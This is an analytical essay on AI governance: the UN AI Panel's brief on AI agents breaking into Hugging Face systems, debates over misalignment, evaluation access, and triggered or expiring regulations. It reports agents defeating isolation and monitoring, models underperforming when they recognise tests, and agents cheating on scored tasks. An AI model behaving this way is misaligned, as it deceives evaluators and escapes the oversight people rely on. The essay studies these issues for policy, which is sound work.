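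The Panel could publish within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure because others had already done the time-consuming work. The Panel would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had not invited outsiders in.

#### What it concluded

The Panel made a broad claim about AI and a narrower one about the incident, that several protections failed together. The brief's text in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* lists network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response. The incident records support this narrower claim well, because the agents could not have got so far if all of those protections had worked.

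The broader claim is that making a system more capable does not correct misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its users did not intend. Ordinary errors, such as wrong answers from missing knowledge, become rarer as a system improves, but a more capable system with the wrong goal may pursue it more effectively. The Panel also found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. One incident can show that such a failure is possible, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it happens.

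The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations. It also did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, which it defines as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Given the available evidence, it was right not to give a probability, and IPCC authors with similarly limited evidence should not give one either.

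The press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was less restrained. In it, the Panel announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and news outlets repeated the phrase. The release does not indicate how confident the members were in this claim. IPCC authors argue over such sentences for days because they know that most people will read nothing else. The Panel published its brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions at the same link, but corrections rarely reach as many people as the first headline.

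#### The dispute over what went wrong

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the brief's whole approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident over others and why it had treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They argued that a harmful shortcut was the natural result after OpenAI gave a system a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its limits weakly. They concluded that the company should be held liable, and that a technical repair to the model would not address the underlying problem.

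Critics are right that the choice of case shapes the findings. A panel that starts with a break-in by AI agents will write about controlling agents, and one that starts with a faulty hiring system will write about discrimination. The Panel could answer this criticism by publishing why it chose a subject and which subjects it turned down.

Their account of the brief treats the company's responsibility less fairly. The press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". The brief also discusses liability, and notes that courts would have trouble deciding what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care. Both explanations may be true, because a company can fail to secure a system that also behaves in ways nobody intended.

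The disagreement about the agents' messages is harder to resolve. The Panel wrote that some agents "willingly" accepted the risk of getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and his co-authors reply that a language model produces text that is plausible given its training and instructions, so nobody should read a motive into that text. Computer records show what the agents did, so the evidence for the break-in does not depend on this question. But any claim about why they did it, or forecast of what similar agents might do elsewhere, relies heavily on their written reasoning.

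### What synthesis cannot fix

Careful reading can show what the existing evidence implies, but it cannot supply missing facts, correct an error that all the tests share, or update old results.

#### Withheld data

To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got access to the finished model, a version OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it works through a problem. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this condition, and nothing suggests that OpenAI used it to change the findings. But later assessors see only what OpenAI approved, so they can't account for any results it didn't approve.

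Testers and companies could agree in advance which findings the testers may publish even if the company objects, with exceptions for secrets that would help an attacker. Companies could also give trusted evaluators deeper access. The UN Panel describes a tool that uses a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check this on a closed model only if they can see that activity. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, includes secure infrastructure for evaluations, which might make companies more willing to allow such access. Some developers already publish anonymised summaries of how people use their models, but they have no common standard. All of these measures are voluntary unless a law requires disclosure.

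#### Tests that models recognise

Running more tests does not correct the error that arises when models recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose a model could complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks but performs worse whenever it recognises a test, and so scores about 30%. If one test has a random error of 10 percentage points, averaging 25 tests reduces that error to 2 points. The assessors would then report 30% with much more confidence, but their estimate would still be about 20 points too low.

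They need evidence without that flaw. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, read its reasoning, or compare its test results with its behaviour after release. The Panel thinks reading the reasoning is promising but warns that the text must faithfully reflect what the model is doing, a point close to the one Tucker and his colleagues dispute. Monitoring after release avoids the artificial test but starts after the public has been exposed to the risk. Incident reports also miss models that people download and run on their own computers.

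#### Results that expire

AI results go out of date while assessors are still writing. Writing on the first full International AI Safety Report ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The IPCC leaves about six months between its last eligible paper and publication, which would be a serious problem for AI assessments.

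Medicine partly solves this problem with living reviews, which researchers update whenever important new evidence appears. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization kept a living guideline on treatments and revised its advice as trials finished. The UN Panel's briefs and the updates to the International AI Safety Report are steps in this direction. Neither is yet a single document where a government can look up any finding, see which models it applies to, and learn whether anyone has checked it since.

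Some findings also stay useful longer than others. METR's figure of 11.3 hours applies to one model and will matter little once better models replace it. Its finding that how testers score cheating can change a result 24-fold will remain useful for as long as people test AI agents this way. Governments that base a rule on an assessment would do better to rely on the longer-lasting findings. A legal limit set at a particular time horizon could be obsolete within a year, while a requirement that testers report how they scored cheating would still make sense for the next model.

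## What makes an international research body legitimate

A government that bases a rule on an assessment has to trust the people who wrote the assessment, and so do the governments it negotiates with. Ministers can ignore even an accurate report because it answers a question they did not ask, or reject it because nobody from their region helped to write it.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

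*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) distinguishes three qualities that affect whether people act on scientific advice. Credibility means that the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. Salience means that the advice answers what decision-makers need to know, in time for them to use it. Legitimacy means that the people affected regard the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their values and interests. A panel that governments created by a proper vote may therefore have legal authority but lack legitimacy in this sense.

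Raising one of these qualities often lowers another. The acid rain programme accepted a national total from the Soviet Union instead of detailed emissions data, which kept both Cold War blocs involved but made the models less precise. The UN Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in while world leaders were meeting in New York, when they were most likely to notice it. To release it in time, the panel published an unedited version that had received far less review than an IPCC report. A panel can also lose salience by trying to be fair to everyone. If 40 countries want 40 subjects covered, each subject may get only a page, and a regulator will learn little about any of them.

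Some practices improve more than one quality. The IPCC's habit of publishing review comments and replies, for instance, helps both credibility and legitimacy.

### How the UN set up its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which the Panel presents its report.

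The UN took applications to the Panel for five weeks in autumn 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 succeeded. Secretary-General Guterres put forward a list of 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026. Governments could nominate candidates but could not vote on each person separately.

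Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained in the vote on its list of members because of the expert Russia had nominated. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, an official summary of the meeting, reports that Ukraine's delegate described close links between this expert and Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Tunisia also abstained. The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, and 117 countries voted for it, including China, Russia and many American allies. The other 72 UN members cast no recorded vote.

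Two safeguards are meant to protect the members' independence. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgment, and members must keep doing so. Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source", according to the United Nations report of July. That promise rules out following orders, but a scientist whose employer builds AI models can know which findings the employer would dislike without being told.

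The Panel's secretariat is inside the UN. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does its own AI policy work, coordinates it. Nine officials from five other UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the July report. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval. But staff who arrange a panel's meetings and notes can influence what busy experts spend their time on.

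### What the Panel can do without American support

The United States let the resolution founding the Panel pass without a vote in August 2025, but objected to the Panel six months later. It is unclear why it waited, since it was willing to stand alone at the same meeting. It demanded a vote there on an unrelated text and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

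When it did, its delegate Lauren Lovelace registered a "strong objection" made "with sovereignty in mind", calling the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Newsday also quotes her as saying "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

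The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The resolution asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance, and the Panel's reports will feed into that meeting. A government that wants no international AI rules could reasonably prefer to stop the process early. Better science would not change its position, because Lovelace objected to the UN's role, not to the quality of the evidence.

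*How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role in AI Governance* (Nabil, 2025) supports a limited role for the UN, unlike some American critics who want it to stay out entirely. Nabil wrote it as a letter to the UN's negotiators on behalf of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American advocacy group.

The Panel can still do much without Washington. It can read published research, consult American scientists and advise the many governments that have no experts of their own. The EU could use its findings in rules that American companies must follow to sell in Europe. But the Panel cannot require any company to hand over data, and the US government, which is best placed to do so, rejects the Panel. Washington has already shown its power over these companies. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues,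 2026) notes that a US export-control directive made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

Two of the panel's members are listed under the United States. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) identifies them as Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist. They bring American expertise, but they do not speak for their government and cannot make commitments for it. Britain's position on acid rain in the 1980s was nearly the reverse. Its government rejected the first limit on sulphur but helped to run and pay for the monitoring, so it could hardly dismiss the measurements as other countries' work.

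### Oweke on balancing science and politics

Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he argued that the Panel has to balance scientific credibility against political legitimacy. Governments can compromise the science if they are too involved, but the findings may be useless to them if they are shut out.

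His "political legitimacy" includes fair representation, but also attention to governments' priorities, which Cash would treat as a separate quality called salience. The distinction matters in practice because a panel could represent every region fairly and still publish nothing a minister can use.

The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, balance political and scientific input through formal procedures that involve governments but leave the writing to scientists. These procedures take time. An IPBES cycle lasts about three years, and an IPCC cycle roughly twice as long.

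Oweke identifies three ways the UN Panel departs from that model. First, it has to report every year, and its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Second, it is more independent of governments. Developing countries had wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Third, the Panel's founding resolution contains almost no rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write and apply the rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states sets them.

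According to Oweke, governments also wanted to keep the UN at a distance. UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, and some give self-interested advice. He writes that member states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. That office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies taking part.

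Oweke concludes that the Panel's choices before its first full annual report will decide whether it becomes the main source of evidence for global AI governance. He is probably right that its lack of procedures is its most urgent problem. After the February vote, Britain's delegate also urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Tucker and colleagues were still asking for those rules in July. Without published rules, outsiders cannot tell whether the Panel followed its own process or changed it for an awkward subject.

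He is less convincing when he cites climate and biodiversity as evidence that a well-balanced body can spur collective action. Governments approved every IPCC summary, yet world emissions kept rising. Balance may be necessary for action, but other things clearly matter more.

### Should governments approve the summary?

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the report. A minister whose officials accepted each sentence will find it hard to call it foreign propaganda. Approval can also improve the text, because delegates notice sentences that non-scientists will misread. The authors attend the approval sessions and can refuse wording that contradicts their evidence.

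Requiring governments to approve a summary can remove much of its content. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments would not approve the matching part of the summary until about three-quarters of it was cut. Delegates had objected to whatever was uncomfortable for their own country. The full chapter was kept, but few politicians read full chapters.

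Approval does not guarantee support either. Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the same report.

The UN Panel has no such approval step. For AI this seems better for now, because approval would slow a report that is already in danger of going out of date, and it would give the two countries with the leading developers a chance to delete sentences about their own companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could review the annual report and attach notes to it. This compromise would make objections public and leave the scientists' text unchanged.

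### Regional balance

Early climate assessments drew their authors mostly from rich countries. According to Frazier, the first IPCC report had about 100 authors, and fewer than 20 were from the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer regions. In a more recent cycle, the Global South's share was about 40%.

The UN Panel began with a better regional balance, though still an uneven one. The table compares each UN regional group's membership, based on the country the July report lists for each person, with what it would be if seats were proportional to the number of countries in each group.

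| UN regional group | Panel members | Members if seats followed the number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 15 | 6 |

If Japan and South Korea count as rich countries, half the panel's members come from the Global South. Western countries still have more than twice their proportional share. A panel chosen only for published work on frontier AI would probably have had an even larger share of members from Western countries, and a larger share from China.

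Regional balance can make the science better as well as fairer. Someone who speaks Tigrinya is more likely to notice that a translation system confuses antibiotics with insecticides. Balance also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings as the view of a few rich countries. At the February meeting, China asked the Panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, and Iran's delegate said the "voice of developing countries must be heard".

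The argument against choosing Panel members for breadth is that it leaves fewer of the 40 seats for specialists in, say, testing AI agents. The resolution allows working groups and outside experts, which can fill some of that gap.

Nationality is also a poor guide to whose interests a person knows or serves. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Both members listed under the United States come from universities, so the four company scientists must be listed under other countries. A limit of two members per nationality therefore does little to curb the influence of one country's industry. The limit of two per employer does more, but it would still allow four people from four companies.

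### Scientists from AI companies

Company scientists know things outsiders don't, such as how developers train and test models before release. A panel without these scientists might misread a technical report or recommend a test that nobody can run. They can also explain the panel's findings to the engineers who would have to act on them.

But members who work for AI companies may go easy on their employers, and readers may suspect them of it even when they do not. Oweke notes that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unwelcome research by their own staff. Four members cannot outvote 36, but they might still have a lot of influence over a paragraph about their industry's models if nobody else in the working group has seen such a model before its release.

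Another version of the plan in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let company scientists advise the main expert committee without deciding what the annual report concludes. No committee member could have direct ties to industry or government. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies and civil society would each have an advisory council. But the committee would also exclude government scientists, including staff of the national safety institutes, who have some of the best access to unreleased models.

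The UN chose disclosure instead, but the public has seen little of it so far. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the July report. They compare the Panel with three other bodies: the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. They are not hostile to the idea of the Panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

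In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an article on a British news site, reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding. But confidential declarations are a weak defence, because the first detailed account of a panel's interests may come from an investigative reporter. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would not require removing anyone.

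### Advice that stops short of recommendations

The founding resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may describe a danger and what is known about possible responses, but may not tell governments which to choose. This helps governments that disagree about rules to accept the same facts. It also keeps scientists out of questions that science cannot settle, such as how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. The *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI diplomacy repeatedly said the Panel's value lay in explaining risks and trade-offs.

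Staying neutral about policy reduces a research body's salience, or its relevance to the decisions governments face. A minister who reads that reliable methods of controlling AI agents are lacking will want to know what to do next. If the scientists will not answer, someone with less knowledge or a stronger interest in the outcome will. On the day the report came out, Guterres, whose office has no duty to be neutral about policy, told governments not to wait.

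It is also hard to keep findings separate from recommendations. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the September brief, quotes panel member Qinghua Lu as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". This is a recommendation, although few people would disagree with it.

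The IPCC avoids much of this difficulty by making conditional statements. Its 2018 report calculated that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require the world's net carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, but it did not tell governments to adopt that limit. An AI panel could similarly state what kinds of access and how many weeks outsiders would need if a government wanted them to check a model before release. The government would still choose the goal, and it could put those requirements into a law.

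### The case for a smaller group

Some people would rather rely on fewer, more capable states. About three years before the Panel existed, Zhang and colleagues proposed a joint institute run by the United States and like-minded allies, partly for this reason. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, expressed a mild version of the idea in September 2026, just after he and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for human control of the most advanced AI. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying a Politico interview, reports that Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. He was talking about oversight of AI and did not criticise the Panel.

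A small group has advantages. Its members can share secret test results, and they have the experts and computers to check claims themselves. The group can also include the United States, which rejects the UN's role but belongs to the G7, the G20 and the network of AI safety institutes. Stubb seemed to have this in mind. He would personally prefer a UN agency similar to the one for atomic energy, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it carried the UN's name.

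A research body run by the G7 or G20 would have weak legitimacy because both groups exclude many countries. The G7 has no African or Latin American member and excludes China, whose companies build some of the leading models. The G20 includes China but leaves out most countries. A government with no seat might reasonably suspect that the body's findings about danger would protect members' companies from competition.

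Capable states do not always agree more easily than a wider group. Germany's chancellor supported the appeal by Stubb and Støre, but at its launch the United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not backed it. A small group is the better choice for hazardous tests and for anything that depends on American cooperation, but not for an assessment that countries outside the group are supposed to accept.

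### Who has used the Panel's work

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed it as talks among governments, technology companies, academics and civil society on how to regulate AI. The Panel had released its 58-page report on 1 July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), so delegates had five days to read it.

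The resolution guaranteed the Panel a place on the agenda in Geneva, which is useful but does not show that anyone relied on its findings. The meeting had no power to turn those findings into rules, and its formal product was a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. A government that cited a particular finding when it changed a law or a budget would be better evidence of influence, but such cases are hard to find so far.

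The most visible user of the Panel's work has been Secretary-General Guterres. When the Panel published its brief on 21 September, he issued a statement of support and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with its work, dpa-AFX reported. His support is weak evidence that governments trust the Panel, because he heads the organisation that houses it.

Stubb and Støre's appeal came out the same day. Some news reports described it as a declaration by 22 countries, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The appeal itself, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards, and the Panel's brief was on the same subject. The leaders must have agreed their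 text before the brief was public, so the same events probably prompted both documents.

In November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he cited recent cyberattacks and AI developers' own warnings in support. A speaker trying to persuade sceptical governments may find a company's admission of risk more striking than a panel's report, even if the report is more reliable.

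The Panel's next test comes in 2027, when it is due to present its first full report. The General Assembly will review its wider agreement on digital technology that year and may decide whether the Panel should continue. Panel members will therefore be writing about the policies and companies of countries that may soon vote on the Panel's future, and the United States will have another chance to object.

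## Rules written alongside the research

The UN Panel will present its first full report in 2027. By then, the EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models will have been in effect for most of a year, and New York's law on frontier AI will be in force. Legislators wrote both laws without waiting for international research. The parallel approach works only if such laws are useful before the science is complete. Its supporters can make this more likely by writing rules that produce evidence, rules that apply only once a test shows a dangerous capability, and rules that are easy to change.

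### Rules that produce evidence

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

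The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine them for misleading answers.

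The Commission's power to demand access may be the most valuable part of the rules for researchers. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol depended on OpenAI's consent, so it had to let the company's staff approve what it published about the model. The Commission's experts would not need that consent.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives developers a simple way to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. The code gives developers two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

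American states have passed lighter laws. New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them. It largely follows California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and usually allows 15 days to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits.

| Law | What developers must do | Start |
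|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test models, report serious incidents and answer the Commission's requests | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks and report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo annual audits | 2028 |

An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, which readers cannot tell from a published framework. An audit's value depends on the auditor's independence. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

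These duties have produced little public evidence so far. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for less than four months, and the New York reports and Illinois audits have not begun. California's first anonymized yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Developers have published safety frameworks and test results, but several did so before any law required it.

Confidentiality may also keep much of the evidence from researchers. The EU's officials must protect trade secrets obtained under the Act, so the Commission could learn a great deal about a model and share almost none of it with academics or other governments. Anonymous summaries are a partial solution, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess who reported what.

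Legislators also have to decide what counts as an incident. The AI Act's definition centres on deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused limited known damage, so a narrow reading might exclude it, although it is among the most informative events of the year. The code of practice probably covers it as a cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear how the duties apply when the system is still unreleased. At a UN summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General Guterres called for more openness about "near misses" as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A duty to report near misses would cover such cases, but officials would have many more reports to read.

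### Rules that wait for a test result

A triggered rule sets in advance what a developer must do if its model reaches a certain capability. A law might require, for example, that once a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer must protect the weights against theft and block certain requests about biology. Until then, the developer would only have to test the model. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because someone who thinks the danger is decades away should expect the rule to burden developers very little until then.

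Companies were the first to try writing rules alongside the research. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic both set the threshold for these safeguards and judged whether its model had reached it.

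The EU's code of practice brings part of this arrangement under public supervision. Developers that sign it must define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They still choose the levels but must show their framework to the AI Office.

The Act itself uses a cruder trigger. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer counts the operations and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add an equally capable model below the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The amount of computation is a poor measure of danger, but a developer can estimate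 it before the model exists, and using it doesn't require agreement on a test.

A capability test comes closer to measuring what legislators care about, but the result may depend on the scoring method. Suppose a duty applied to any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours. METR's usual scoring rule gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, so the duty would not apply. If METR left out the attempts in which the model cheated, the figure would be 71 hours and the duty would apply. If a law specified only the number of hours, whoever scored the test would in effect decide which models it covered.

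The threshold is partly a political choice because it reflects how much risk a society will accept. Elected politicians could decide which danger to prevent, and a public institute could choose the test for it and replace the test when it goes out of date. Someone other than the developer should do the final measurement, since a developer can save money by keeping its model's score just below the threshold.

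Even an independent tester can get the wrong answer. A model that does worse on tasks it recognises as tests might score 40% when it could complete 60%, so a rule that applies at 50% would not apply to it. A model can also become more capable after release, when people connect it to better tools or find better ways to instruct it. Regulators would have to repeat the test, but they could not recall a model whose weights the developer had already published.

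The law therefore has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. It could free the developer from the duty until someone proves the capability, or apply the duty until the developer rules the capability out. Anthropic took the second, stricter approach in 2025. As a rough guide, the general rule in the worked example is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 16%. On that basis, the duty should apply if an inconclusive test leaves that chance at 30% but not at 5%. A 5% chance would justify the duty only if the possible loss were much larger than in the example.

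The hardest triggers to design are those that would stop a company from training or releasing a model. A halt caused by a false alarm would cost the company far more than adding some security, and the company would have good reason to dispute the test. Governments would probably do better to impose moderate duties when signs of danger are early and uncertain, and to order a halt only when several kinds of evidence agree.

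### Rules that are easy to change

To protect against different kinds of mistakes, a legislature can require a review by a set date, let a rule expire unless legislators vote to renew it, or give a regulator the power to update technical details.

A review date only requires someone to re-examine the rule. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a full evaluation by August 2029, five years after it entered into force. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double between eight and fifteen times over those five years. The Commission's power to adjust the computing threshold is therefore more useful than the review. The Commission can use it without a new law, provided that neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object. California has a weaker version, in which a state department must recommend updates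 to the law's main definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

An expiry clause changes what happens if politicians do nothing. It appeals to people who fear that a bad rule would last forever, but it can end a useful rule just as easily. In the worked example, a legislature that cannot agree on anything after the research is done keeps the general rule if there is no expiry clause, at an expected cost of 18 in the second period. With an expiry clause, the rule lapses and the expected cost is 20. The expiry clause is better only if the danger is less than 16% likely.

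An expiry date also doesn't strengthen a weak rule. In the worked example, the freedom to strengthen the rule was worth slightly more than the freedom to drop it. Ozone negotiators dealt with this by letting members tighten existing limits with a two-thirds vote. An AI law could similarly let a regulator add a test or shorten a reporting deadline, but require a new legislative vote for any new kind of duty.

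The usual approach for a treaty is a framework convention, with protocols added later. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues proposed one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Members would agree to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and make important decisions about its future legitimately and inclusively. Separate protocols would deal with particular problems, so governments could begin to cooperate before settling every dispute.

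McBride and Thierer think this kind of treaty promises too much and achieves too little. They describe the Council of Europe's convention, like many earlier efforts, as a statement of principles that leaves unclear how anyone would carry them out. Nuclear treaties, they argue, had a clear goal, and inspectors could look for parts that were scarce, expensive or hard to move, whereas inspectors of AI would need access to the models themselves. They add that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on the military use of AI, and that a treaty limiting what AI systems can do might conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

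These are serious objections to a protocol that would cap what companies may train. They are much weaker against a protocol on shared test methods or incident alerts, because a government can supply those without letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. McBride and Thierer also point out that companies refused to give the first safety institutes early access to their models, but some companies have since let the British and American institutes test models before release.

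The conventions on acid rain, ozone and climate had a different weakness, which is that none of them set a date for the first limit. Members of an AI convention could avoid an open-ended wait by signing a modest protocol on incident reporting along with the convention and agreeing on a date to vote on the next protocol. That might drive away a few reluctant governments, which would defeat part of the purpose if the United States or China were among them.

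### Whether light duties entrench large firms

Those who want research to come first can reply that even a modest duty favours large companies, because the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork depends only partly on a company's size. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales, but 25% from one with $20 million. Established companies might then welcome a rule that keeps competitors out, and defend it even if later evidence counted against it.

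The EU's 2018 data protection law (GDPR) provides some evidence for this. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that shortly after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside companies for services such as advertising and analytics. The market for these services became 17% more concentrated because websites tended to drop the smaller companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.

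That law applied to organisations of almost every size, however, while the main duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws apply only to the few developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Start-ups below the revenue threshold avoid most of the cost, so these laws should burden the largest companies more than their challengers. Some companies may try to stay just below the threshold, but few would give up much revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework.

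However, a small company may build a very capable model cheaply, and the exemption would then leave the regulator with no reports about it. Lowering the threshold would give the regulator better evidence but bring back the risk of entrenchment. Governments could reduce this conflict by testing small developers' models at public expense and requiring only short incident reports from them.

The claim that governments seldom repeal rules has mixed support. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry clause makes it possible for a rule to end, but whether it does depends on the politics at the time.

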